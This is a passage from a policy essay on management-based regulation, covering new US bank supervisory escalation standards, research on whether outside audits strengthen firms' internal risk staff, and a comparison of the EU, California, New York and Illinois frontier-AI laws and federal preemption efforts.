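American regulators have mostly acted on Bowman's reading. The Federal Reserve gave its examiners new principles in October 2025 and expanded them in April 2026. The OCC and FDIC's August 2026 rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Both the principles and the rule require examiners to show greater danger before escalating. The table combines Guynn and Williams's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026)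 with the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026).

| Response | Federal Reserve | OCC and FDIC |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding observation | Any lesser shortcoming | Any lesser shortcoming, including weak policies and procedures |
| Matter requiring attention, on safety grounds | A significant probability of significant harm to the bank's finances, or such harm already done | Imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm in foreseeable conditions, or has already done so |
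| Enforcement action for an unsafe practice | An "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, meaning substantially more than significant, or such harm already done | Imprudent conduct that is likely to cause material financial harm, or has already done so |

Under the OCC and FDIC's rule, a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also counts as harm, and examiners can issue a matter requiring attention for a substantive breach of banking law.

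Some commenters on the rule objected that it is often too late to prevent harm once it is likely. Others said the standard would stop regulators from acting on improbable but severe dangers. The OCC and FDIC replied that matters requiring attention have a lower threshold, so examiners can act earlier. The agencies had invited comments on defining "likely" as a percentage, such as 10% or 51%, but declined to set one.

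The reply is reasonable for the lower rung. The two agencies say that a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022, so an examiner could have issued a matter requiring attention to Silicon Valley Bank over its exposure. One of the Federal Reserve's tests also supports the reply, because it treats harm as significant if an estimated loss would leave a bank less than well capitalised with its assets at market value. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had about $16 billion of equity and about $15 billion of unrecognised losses on bonds it intended to hold.

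A 32nd finding would not have saved the bank, though. Its examiners needed stronger measures, and the new standards make those harder to use. The OCC and FDIC state that failing to correct a matter requiring attention does not by itself count as an unsafe practice. A bank has a duty to correct the problem, but if it does nothing, the examiner has to show separately that harm has become likely. This undermines the pyramid, which depends on firms facing a harsher response for ignoring a warning.

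Improbable disasters are the other weak point. Suppose a practice gives a bank a 2% chance of failing each year. Few people would call failure "likely" next year, although the chance over 20 years is about 33%. The two agencies left the time horizon to be settled case by case, so an examiner might succeed in arguing for a longer one, but the bank's lawyers would have plenty of counterarguments.

Commenters also argued that poor procedures can give early warning of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC answered that the commenters had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match the agencies' own experience. Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that banks with stronger risk functions had lower tail risk is evidence for the link, though it does not prove causation. In a less contentious change, the Federal Reserve requires examiners to describe each fault in plain language, including what the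 situation would look like once corrected, which should help banks of every kind.

Two of the Federal Reserve's changes directly affect internal risk functions. First, examiners must now normally accept internal auditors' confirmation that a bank has fixed a problem, unless they have judged internal audit to be ineffective or it has not checked the repair. This gives internal auditors more influence, since their confirmation can close a finding, but it also gives managers a stronger reason to pressure them. Second, Guynn and Williams tell examiners to close a finding without waiting to see whether the repair lasts, and to issue a new one if it doesn't.

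The other change rewards a bank that finds a serious fault itself and promptly starts to correct it in a way examiners consider reasonable. Examiners will presume that such a fault deserves only a non-binding observation. Coal-mine inspectors treated recorded hazards similarly. The reward should encourage banks to look for their own faults, and Toffel and Short's results give some reason to expect that banks that report their faults will improve.

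The EPA's discount requires the company to finish the correction, however, while a bank can qualify by starting one. Silicon Valley Bank, which started many corrections, could therefore have qualified without finishing them. A safer version would automatically turn the observation into a matter requiring attention if the bank missed its own deadline.

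## Telling whether internal capability has grown

A regulator that rewards firms for finding their own faults needs to know whether they are getting better at it. After an outside check begins, a firm may have fewer accidents, write more procedures, or have risk staff who find more problems and win more arguments with managers. Only the last is evidence of crowding in, and only if the check caused it, though people often treat the three results as interchangeable.

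Accidents can fall even as a firm's risk staff get weaker. Inspectors may be finding the faults themselves, like the most accurate government laboratory in the earlier example. The firm may also be producing less, or it may have been lucky.

An auditor who counts manuals and training sessions can record an improvement even when a firm's staff behave as they did before. Parker and Nielsen (2006), in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, describe a cartel among fire-protection companies in Queensland. Two of the companies, both owned by Tyco, had manuals on competition law, and in late 1995 a company lawyer trained their Brisbane managers. One manager in the cartel skipped the training and kept going to the cartel's meetings until May 1997. The managers who attended the training told the lawyer nothing about the cartel.

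### What a convincing study would measure

Suppose a regulator wants to audit the risk systems of 40 chemical companies but has enough staff for only 20 this year. It could choose the first 20 by lottery and audit the others later. Researchers would measure the same things at all 40 companies before the first audits and again a year afterwards.

Regulators could plant 20 known faults at each company and count how many its staff caught. They could also record who first found each serious real fault, and what managers did when risk staff objected. Ideally they would count only objections that would delay a product or cost a substantial sum, because managers lose nothing by agreeing to minor changes such as rewording a form.

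Suppose the audited companies caught 50% of the planted faults before the audits and 70% afterwards, while the others went from 50% to 58%. The estimated effect of the audits is

(70 − 50) − (58 − 50) = 12 percentage points.

The unaudited companies may have improved because they knew their turn was coming, or because the planted faults made their staff more alert. Even with 400 planted faults per group in each round, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22 points. The true uncertainty is larger because all the results at one company depend on the same few people.

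If the regulator does not choose which firms to audit by lottery, researchers would need comparison firms in the same industry, of similar size and record, whose results had been moving in the same direction before the audits. Firms that the regulator audited because of an accident would probably have improved anyway. Comparing two plants owned by the same company is also unreliable, because head office may pass on what it learned from the audited plant. Measuring again a year or two after the auditors left would show whether the improvement lasted.

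No published study seems to have done all this. The research on banks' risk functions, for example, measured how strong the functions were but not whether supervisors had strengthened them. Most of the evidence from inside firms comes from interviews and surveys, which are better at explaining how an outside check could strengthen risk staff than at showing how often it does.

### Privacy officers with a vague law behind them

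Critics have long called American privacy law weak, incomplete and confusing. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan studied what companies actually did under it, a question nobody had examined at length since 1994. They interviewed chief privacy officers whom peers had named as leaders in the field, and the officers said their role was gaining influence.

Part of the explanation was the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company cannot tell from that phrase whether a new product is acceptable, so executives needed someone who could predict what the commission and customers would object to, preferably while engineers were still designing the product. The commission was also bringing cases, so a bad guess could be expensive. Without enforcement, the law's vagueness would probably have helped managers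 who wanted to ignore the privacy officer.

Bamberger and Mulligan later extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and Britain. They told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that, besides privacy officers, they had interviewed regulators and also engineers and others in the officers' firms. *The Modern Privacy Function*, which drew on almost 100 interviews, reported that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, although the two countries' laws were very different. The publisher's summary of their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, says that both countries had relatively ambiguous rules. In France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, companies tended to develop compliance processes that had less effect on everyday decisions.

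This research examines the right result, since an officer who can change a product's design has persuaded others in the company. But an officer whom managers ignored was unlikely to be named as a leader, so the interviews are weak evidence about ordinary companies. The officers were also describing their own importance, although the engineers could partly check those accounts.

Vagueness may not have been the cause, either. German law required many companies to appoint a data protection officer and protected the officer's independence. Most American states had passed laws that forced companies to tell customers about data breaches, which gave boards another reason to listen to their privacy staff. Five countries are too few to separate these explanations. The safest conclusion is that a regulator can strengthen risk staff by leaving them some questions of judgement, provided it punishes firms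 that answer them badly.

### Half-built systems in large Australian businesses

In 2003–04 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission received 48,724 complaints and inquiries. It investigated 634 and took 20 to court. Because it could pursue so few, it had spent more than a decade encouraging businesses to police themselves, and when it settled a case it usually required the business to have a compliance system.

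Parker and Nielsen asked 999 large businesses which of 21 specific parts of a good compliance system they had. About 46% had a quarter of the parts or fewer, and only 6% had more than three-quarters. Parker and Nielsen later used the same survey to test responsive regulation.

| Part of the system | Businesses that had it |
|---|---|
| A clear procedure for customers' complaints | 91% |
| A written policy on competition and consumer law | 45% |
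| A review by an outside consultant in the past five years | 35% |
| Regular compliance reports from managers | 26% |
| Compliance measures in the corporate plan | 20% |
| An employee disciplined for breaking the policy in the past five years | 12% |

Complaint procedures help a business keep its customers, so they are worth having even if no regulator asks for them. Disciplining a manager is unpleasant and brings no obvious profit. Businesses seem to have adopted the measures that were cheap or useful to them and largely avoided the rest.

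Businesses that the commission had investigated had more compliance system elements of every kind except complaint handling, which is consistent with crowding in. Those that the commission had also forced to install a compliance system were more likely to measure compliance and discipline staff, but no more likely to have the other elements.

But Parker and Nielsen surveyed each business only once, so they could not see what it had done before the investigation. Only 20% of the businesses on the commission's published list of enforcement cases replied, compared with 43% of all businesses approached. Businesses that had built a good system after being caught may have been more willing to answer.

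Most of the 21 questions also concerned procedures. A separate set covered how managers treated compliance staff in practice. Respondents mostly agreed that these staff could easily reach top management, and mostly disagreed that line managers often ignored their advice. They were less sure that the company gave compliance enough resources. These questions are better for detecting crowding in, but 42% of respondents were chief executives, company secretaries or finance chiefs. A regulator should put the same questions to the compliance staff.

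### The same safety system at different mines

A company's safety system can fail at the sites where people get hurt, even when head office is committed to it. *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) draws on 151 interviews at 13 Australian mines belonging to two companies. One company, given the pseudonym Minerals Inc, had introduced common safety standards, audits and an incident database about seven years earlier. Its recorded incidents had fallen steadily, and some of its mines had won safety awards.

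Yet on a ranking that combined five years of injury figures and internal audit results, the worst of the five Minerals Inc mines in the study did twice as badly as the best. The other company, which had only recently begun to introduce common standards, had about as much variation among its eight mines. The comparison is rough, because Minerals Inc's mines might have differed even more before the standards, but it suggests that a common system does not by itself bring weak sites up to the level of strong ones.

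Gunningham and Sinclair thought mistrust between workers and managers was the main reason. At the low-ranked mines, workers were reluctant to report incidents because they feared they would "get nailed for something". The junior managers who supervised crews underground were supposed to make the system work. Several said their superiors had humiliated them for safety decisions that held up production, and one said he would not let it happen again. At one of the best mines, the manager had shut down production at great expense to fix a safety problem.

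One mine required workers to complete a safety card before every shift and every new job. Many filled in a week's worth of cards at home in advance, so an auditor would have found complete records for risks that nobody had looked at.

Mistrust may result from poor safety as well as cause it, since some of the mistrust dated from an old accident or a management blunder. The gap between mines may also be larger than the ranking suggests, because the ranking relied partly on injuries that workers had reported. Still, the interviews show how a company could improve its central risk function and leave its worst sites almost unchanged, which an auditor who stays at head office would miss.

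A shortage of safety reports can be a warning. A gold mine at Beaconsfield in Tasmania partly collapsed in 2006, killing one miner. An investigation cited in *A Cluster of Mistrust* (Gunningham and Sinclair) found that mistrust had already undermined safety reporting there. Regulators can add to the problem. In New South Wales, the mines inspectorate turned from persuasion to tough prosecution after a disaster. *Regulation and the role of trust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) concluded that this could be as counterproductive as the cosy relationship it replaced. If reports fall after a regulator starts prosecuting, workers may have stopped reporting problems.

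### The argument that compliance systems are for show

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec would see the cards that miners filled in at home as an example of a general problem. American law reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance system, but judges and regulators can't easily tell an effective system from an imitation. Krawiec argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that companies can therefore reduce their liability without changing their conduct. Honest companies also have to pay for these systems, because going without one has become legally dangerous.

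Krawiec found only three large studies of whether the kinds of system recommended in American sentencing guidelines prevented lawbreaking, and none found that they did. In the most recent, by Marie McKendall and colleagues, companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety law. McKendall and her colleagues suspected that some companies used the systems to hide managers' involvement or reduce their own liability.

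Companies may also have installed the systems because they had already been in trouble, as many Australian businesses did. That would produce the same pattern even if the systems helped a little. The studies are strong evidence against giving a company credit for having the recommended features. They are weaker evidence about the effect of risk staff who can overrule a manager, because a company can have every recommended feature and still ignore its risk staff.

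*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly treated the mere existence of a grievance procedure or an anti-harassment policy as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the law required them to judge something they could not observe, such as an employer's intent.

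*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges did this. In one case, the employer's policy told a woman to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused. It did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but still ruled for the employer, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do".

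Some of those employers might have won anyway, because a judge may look less closely at a policy when the rest of the employee's case is weak. But that doesn't easily explain the harassment ruling. A regulator judging whether managers listen to their risk staff faces the same temptation to rely on a written policy, because the policy is easy to read and the managers' behavior is hard to observe.

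The accounting scholar Michael Power argued more broadly in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits had spread partly because they comfort outsiders, even when they reveal little about the work itself. Auditors check an organisation's system of control, and the organisation learns to produce whatever they can check. People who distrusted the organisation then have to decide whether to trust the audit. Gunningham and Sinclair saw something similar at the mines, where many middle managers resented audits as a threat to their independence and treated them as a formality.

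Power's explanation of why audits can become rituals is more convincing than his evidence of how often they do. His argument applies most strongly to audits that consist of reading documents. A well-kept file is less likely to satisfy an auditor who plants a fault or traces an argument that risk staff lost, though a firm can learn to prepare for those tests too.

Parker and Nielsen accept that most Australian compliance systems were partial and half-hearted, but they do not think regulators should give up on them. In their survey, businesses with more parts of a system also tended to manage compliance better in practice, and those businesses reported obeying the law more. This is weak support, because all these answers came from the same questionnaire.

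Their argument about courts is stronger. When the mortgage company Wizard told an Australian court that it had set up a compliance programme with a full-time officer, cross-examination revealed that the officer had several other duties. The company never produced the written programme, and the judge was not impressed. Courts can recognise a superficial system after a company has broken the law, but Parker and Nielsen admit that this is much harder beforehand, when a regulator trying to prevent a disaster has to judge the system.

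In a more recent review, *Compliance Management Systems: Do They Make a Difference?*, Coglianese and Nash found that firms with certain kinds of system had fewer violations and managed risks better, though the effects were modest. They thought managers' attitudes and the firm's culture mattered too. These results suggest that not all compliance systems are cosmetic. But firms with committed managers are also more likely to adopt a good system, so the system may explain only part of the difference.

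There is also evidence that accountability matters. Krieger and colleagues cite research on American employers which found that diversity training and networking programmes did little for women and minorities, while agreements that held employers to specific hiring and promotion goals increased the number of women and minority managers. A regulator can reward evidence that a firm's system changes decisions, though the sceptics are largely right that it should not reward a firm just for having one.

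### Indicators and how they mislead

A regulator that can't run a full experiment can still track a few indicators over time. Each indicator can improve for reasons other than greater internal capability, so it needs a second measurement to check it.

| Indicator | Change to expect from stronger risk staff | How it can mislead | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of serious faults that the firm found first | It rises | Inspectors are looking less | Faults found per inspector-day |
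| Objections upheld | Managers accept more objections that cost them money | Staff raise only the objections they expect to win | How many objections staff raise, and which ones they dropped |
| Time to correct serious faults | It falls | Managers mark faults as fixed when they are not | Age of open cases, and a return visit to some closed ones |
| Staff and budget | They grow faster than the business | New staff spend their time preparing documents for the auditor | A sample of what staff did last month |
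| Turnover of risk heads | Fewer leave after a dispute | A head who never objects may stay for years | A private interview with each one who leaves |

The share of faults found internally seems to be the best single measure of detection, but it also depends on how hard others look. If a firm finds 30 serious faults and inspectors find another 20, the firm's share is 60%. If inspectors then halve their visits and find 10, the firm's share rises to 75% even though it still finds 30.

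Average correction times usually leave out faults that nobody has corrected yet. A firm that fixes nine easy faults in ten days each and ignores a dangerous one for a year can truthfully report an average of ten days. The mines had large backlogs of overdue safety actions, which such an average would not have shown. The share of serious faults still open after 90 days is harder to distort.

The success rate of objections can fall as risk staff grow stronger. A timid team might raise five safe objections and win all of them, while a confident team raises 20 and wins 12, changing more decisions despite its lower success rate. Regulators would therefore do better to count the costly objections that managers accepted and read a few of the files on those they rejected.

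Budgets are an ambiguous sign of internal capability, whether they rise or fall. Spencer Stuart's *The Chief Privacy Officer's New Priorities* reports that some organisations are scaling back their traditional privacy teams and moving the resources elsewhere. Spencer Stuart recruits executives, so it has an interest in describing their jobs as changing, but the report is plausible. A smaller privacy budget could mean that the privacy officer has lost influence, or that the same people now work on privacy in a different team.

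High turnover is also hard to interpret. The mines with the worst relations between workers and managers had the highest manager turnover, perhaps because the job was so unpleasant or because head office kept replacing managers who failed. One departure proves little, but if two heads of risk in a row leave soon after opposing the chief executive, the regulator should ask why.

### When internal fault reports double

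Suppose a chemical company's staff report 40 serious faults in the year before system audits begin and 80 in the year after. The company says its staff have become better at finding faults. A local newspaper says the plant has become more dangerous. The number of reports can't settle the dispute, because

reports = serious faults × share that staff find and report.

The regulator also knows how many faults its own inspectors found, and it planted 40 test faults each year. The table assumes that inspectors worked equally hard in both years and found a quarter of the faults that staff missed.

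| | Year before | Year after, if detection improved | Year after, if safety worsened | Year after, if both happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious faults at the plant | 100 | 100 | 200 | 128 |
| Reported by staff | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Missed by staff | 60 | 20 | 120 | 48 |
| Found only by inspectors | 15 | 5 | 30 | 12 |
| Planted faults caught, out of 40 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 25 |
| Share of known faults that staff found first | 73% | 94% | 73% | 87% |

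The regulator can't see the total number of faults or the number missed, but it can see the figures in the other rows. If detection has improved, staff will catch more planted faults and inspectors will find fewer real ones. If the plant has instead become more dangerous, staff will catch no more planted faults than before, and inspectors will find twice as many real ones.

The mixed case is easy to overlook because staff catch more of the planted faults and inspectors find slightly fewer real ones. But if staff catch 25 of the 40 planted faults (62.5%) and report 80 real ones, the plant probably has about 128 real faults, 28% more than before. The risk staff have improved while the plant's equipment or working practices are getting worse. The regulator should credit the company for the improvement and find out what is causing the extra faults.

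Forty planted faults are enough to separate the two extreme cases but not to measure a mixture precisely. Catching 25 of them is consistent with a true detection rate from just under half to about three-quarters. The regulator should therefore check that the planted-fault results agree with the inspectors' findings before drawing a conclusion.

Reports can also double because staff are reporting less serious faults, especially if the regulator rewards companies for reporting themselves or managers pay a bonus for each report. To check, an engineer from outside the company could grade how serious the faults are in a sample of reports from both years, without knowing which year each came from. If the later reports are mostly about labels and paperwork, the doubling is not evidence of better detection.

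If staff have become better at finding faults and managers repair what they find, reports should eventually fall because the plant has fewer faults left. Staff should still catch about 32 of the 40 planted faults. If reports fall and staff also catch fewer planted faults, they have probably stopped looking.

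## What AI laws already ask of developers' risk functions

Four laws require developers of the most capable AI models to plan how they will manage catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act has applied to these developers since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect in January 2027. Like other management-based rules, all four leave most of the risk management to the developer, but they differ in how much the government can check.

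### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 55* requires the developer to test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, and to reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

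Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts led the drafting, and their statement, published by the Future of Life Institute, suggests that the chapter concerns only about 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, but under the EU AI Act a developer that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused.

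A signatory first writes a framework that defines tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier requires and the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The framework also estimates when the signatory's models will pass the highest tier they have reached. Before releasing a model, the signatory must consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

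The developer therefore decides what counts as acceptable, although the framework has to be "state-of-the-art". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the framework unredacted but does not approve it. The developer must adopt the framework at least two weeks before release and send it within five business days of adopting it, so officials may have only about a week to read it. A second document, the Model Report, explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. It is due by the day of release, but the AI Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. Officials could hardly approve a model on that timetable, and if the reasoning is poor, they will often have to object when people are already using the model.

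The chapter presumes that a developer has allocated responsibility properly if it adopts a version of the three lines model suited to its risks. In this model, the heads of research and products manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they do this and must not also be responsible for research or products. An internal auditor or similar person checks the whole system and reports to the board or another independent body.

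But the chapter does not specify who appoints or dismisses the chief risk officer or sets their pay. The American standards for large banks give these decisions to the board or its risk committee. The chapter mentions incentives and "sufficient independence" for risk staff only as examples of a healthy risk culture. Another example is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Boeing's 2016 survey suggests that such a survey could be very informative if the regulator sees the answers.

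At least once a year, a signatory must also assess whether its framework is adequate and record each departure from it, with reasons. This assessment is the closest thing in the four laws to Braithwaite's overruling report. But the signatory must automatically send the AI Office only its framework, not the assessment, so officials may have to ask for it. And if the framework leaves a decision to management, management can reject the risk staff's advice without departing from the framework.

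Signatories must also have outside evaluators test a model, unless it closely resembles one already judged safe or they cannot find anyone qualified after a sufficient search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The evaluators must be financially independent of the developer and should get adequate access, which may include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter asks for outside checks of the risk system, as distinct from the model, only "as appropriate".

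### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Act lets it demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require access to the source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the main duties or for withholding documents or access.

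These are strong powers, but they concern documents and models. The articles that grant them do not mention interviewing staff, which is how an auditor would learn whether a risk officer had stopped objecting. The AI Office can partly make up for this with the developer's records. Signatories must record the key decisions in their risk assessments and hand over those records on request, so an official could choose a release that probably caused an argument and ask for everything written about it.

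### California and the broken promise

California's law is much shorter. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. Each must write and publish a framework for catastrophic risk, broadly meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework covers how the developer sets danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, secures its models and governs itself.

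The developer must also follow the framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The state can therefore punish a company for breaking rules that no agency approved, as was also possible under the American oil-spill rules of 1981.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how much then depends on the framework's wording. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. An official who had to approve the framework might have noticed the ambiguity before it led to a dispute.

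The law also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. It requires them only to describe how they "approach" each topic, and a promise to consider test results carefully is much harder to break than a promise not to release a model until it passes a particular test. Developers can also write exceptions into their frameworks. In April 2025, before the law existed, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

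Nor is the penalty large enough to deter by itself. Suppose a developer with revenue of $10 billion has promised a safety test that would delay a release and cost it $20 million. Skipping the test would cost at most $1 million in California if a court treated it as one violation, so the fine would not persuade the developer to run the test even if the state were certain to find out. The EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. That would be enough if the developer saw more than about a 7% chance of paying it, because

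0.07 × $300 million = $21 million.

Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the difference in practice is smaller. In California, the developer may also worry more about bad publicity than about the fine. But a fine of 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered will rarely decide a dispute between a risk officer and a head of product. California lawmakers had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill.

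### How California treats risk staff

SB 53 does not require developers to have a risk officer, independent or not, but it does protect some of the people who would work for one. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, which can include a breach of the developer's own framework. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection, so an outside tester on contract may have less reason to speak up than an employee doing the same work.

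Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting, update them monthly on the status of their reports, and brief directors on the reports at least quarterly. Braithwaite would have made reporting a duty. California gives employees the right to report but doesn't require it, so an employee who fears for their career can lawfully stay silent even when management has overruled a serious warning.

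Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them. The law partly covers this use by requiring developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk it poses. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish these assessments. The final text, as summarised by the California Legislature, keeps the summaries confidential and exempts them from public records requests. This probably makes the summaries franker, just as the confidentiality of bank examinations seems to make internal audits franker. But the law does not require the Office of Emergency Services to judge the quality of the assessments.

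### New York's supervising office

New York's legislature originally passed a tougher law, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but announced that the legislature had agreed to change it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed the amendments in March 2026. They cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to the AI Law Wiki. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the required frameworks are now identical to California's.

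The main difference is that New York will have a specialised supervisor. The law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates the state's banks and insurers. Government Technology reports that the office will assess large developers and publish an annual report. Developers will pay for at least part of the office's work and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. California normally allows 15 days.

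The office can also make rules, and the department already regulates firms' internal risk functions. Since 2017 its cybersecurity regulation has required financial firms to assess their own risks, appoint a chief information security officer who reports to the board, and certify each year whether they comply. A similar rule for AI developers would fill some of the gaps in the statute. Developers would probably argue in court that the legislature had not authorised it, since the statute closely follows a Californian law based on disclosure. If the office only collects frameworks and reports on them, it will repeat the practice of many of California's workplace inspectors, who checked only that a written programme existed.

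### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois has come closest to requiring a system audit. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in January 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors need proven expertise in frontier model safety and must have no financial conflicts of interest. They will assess the developer's internal controls and judge whether it has substantially complied with the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send both to the state.

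The reference to internal controls lets the auditor examine how the risk staff work as well as whether the documents exist. However, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as checking whether companies follow their own standards. A developer that follows a weak framework could therefore receive an excellent report. *Show Your Work* also says that New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, which was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

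The developer will also hire the auditor, an arrangement that produced badly misleading pollution reports in Gujarat. A rule against financial conflicts excludes an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but the auditor will still want to be hired again next year. Few firms will have the required expertise, and few developers will need audits, so losing one client could be serious for an auditor. Illinois could reduce the problem by choosing the auditors itself or by repeating part of some audits.

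### How the four laws compare

The table compares the four laws with the main elements of Braithwaite's scheme. The entries for the EU apply to developers that follow the Code.

| Element | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The developer, to a detailed outline | The developer, on topics the law lists | As in California | Much as in California |
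| Who approves them | Nobody, though the Commission can order changes later | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Must the internal risk function be independent? | Largely: a risk executive separate from research and products, and internal audit | No | No | No, but auditors assess internal controls |
| Must anyone report an overruling? | No, but the developer records departures from its framework | No, but risk staff may report dangers | No | No, but staff have an internal reporting channel |
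| Who may inspect | The AI Office can demand documents and test models | No routine inspection | A state office assesses developers | A private auditor, yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

No regulator in these places approves a developer's framework. This may be sensible for now, since officials do not yet know what a good framework looks like. They could instead require approval only when a developer wants to weaken its framework. This would take less work than approving every framework, because comparing two versions of a document is easier than judging the first one from nothing. It would also stop developers from lowering their standards without approval shortly before a release.

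The lack of a requirement to report when management overrules risk staff is harder to excuse. Such reports would take almost no effort and would help the regulator find the decisions most worth examining. The law could require the head of risk to notify the regulator within a few days whenever a developer released a model, or began using it widely inside the company, against the written advice of its risk staff. The regulator would also need to read some of the advice that management accepted, in case staff had softened it to avoid a report.

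The laws do little about dangers that a developer leaves out of its framework. The EU's list of four dangers and California's requirement to cover internal use both help, but neither addresses a danger that only the developer has noticed.

Politics explains some of these gaps. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary rules, concludes that the strictest American bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California's governor, for example, vetoed a 2024 bill that included annual outside audits. A law that copies what the leading developers already do still stops them from quietly dropping those practices and forces less careful competitors to adopt them, but it is unlikely to make the leaders' own risk staff much stronger.

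### Attempts to override the state laws

The three state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has since contested every federal move to override such laws.

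Congress could override state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The same week, OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which the federal government would adopt recent and pending state laws as a national standard (Khan, 2026).

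In July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size, according to the sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases. It would also replace only the parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws that concern transparency, audits and incident reporting. OpenAI supports the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

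The effect on risk functions would be mixed. Developers would face a single national audit requirement, whereas California and New York have none. But states could no longer require better audits than the federal ones. A state law on who may dismiss a risk officer might survive because it concerns none of the three subjects, though the courts would have to decide.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay that otherwise sees progress in the bill, warns that if a court struck down the bill's federal duties, its ban on state laws could remain, leaving developers subject to neither federal duties nor state laws. Technology companies have often challenged disclosure laws as violations of free speech. The essay argues that one extra sentence tying the ban to the duties would fix the problem, and it is hard to see a good reason for leaving it out.

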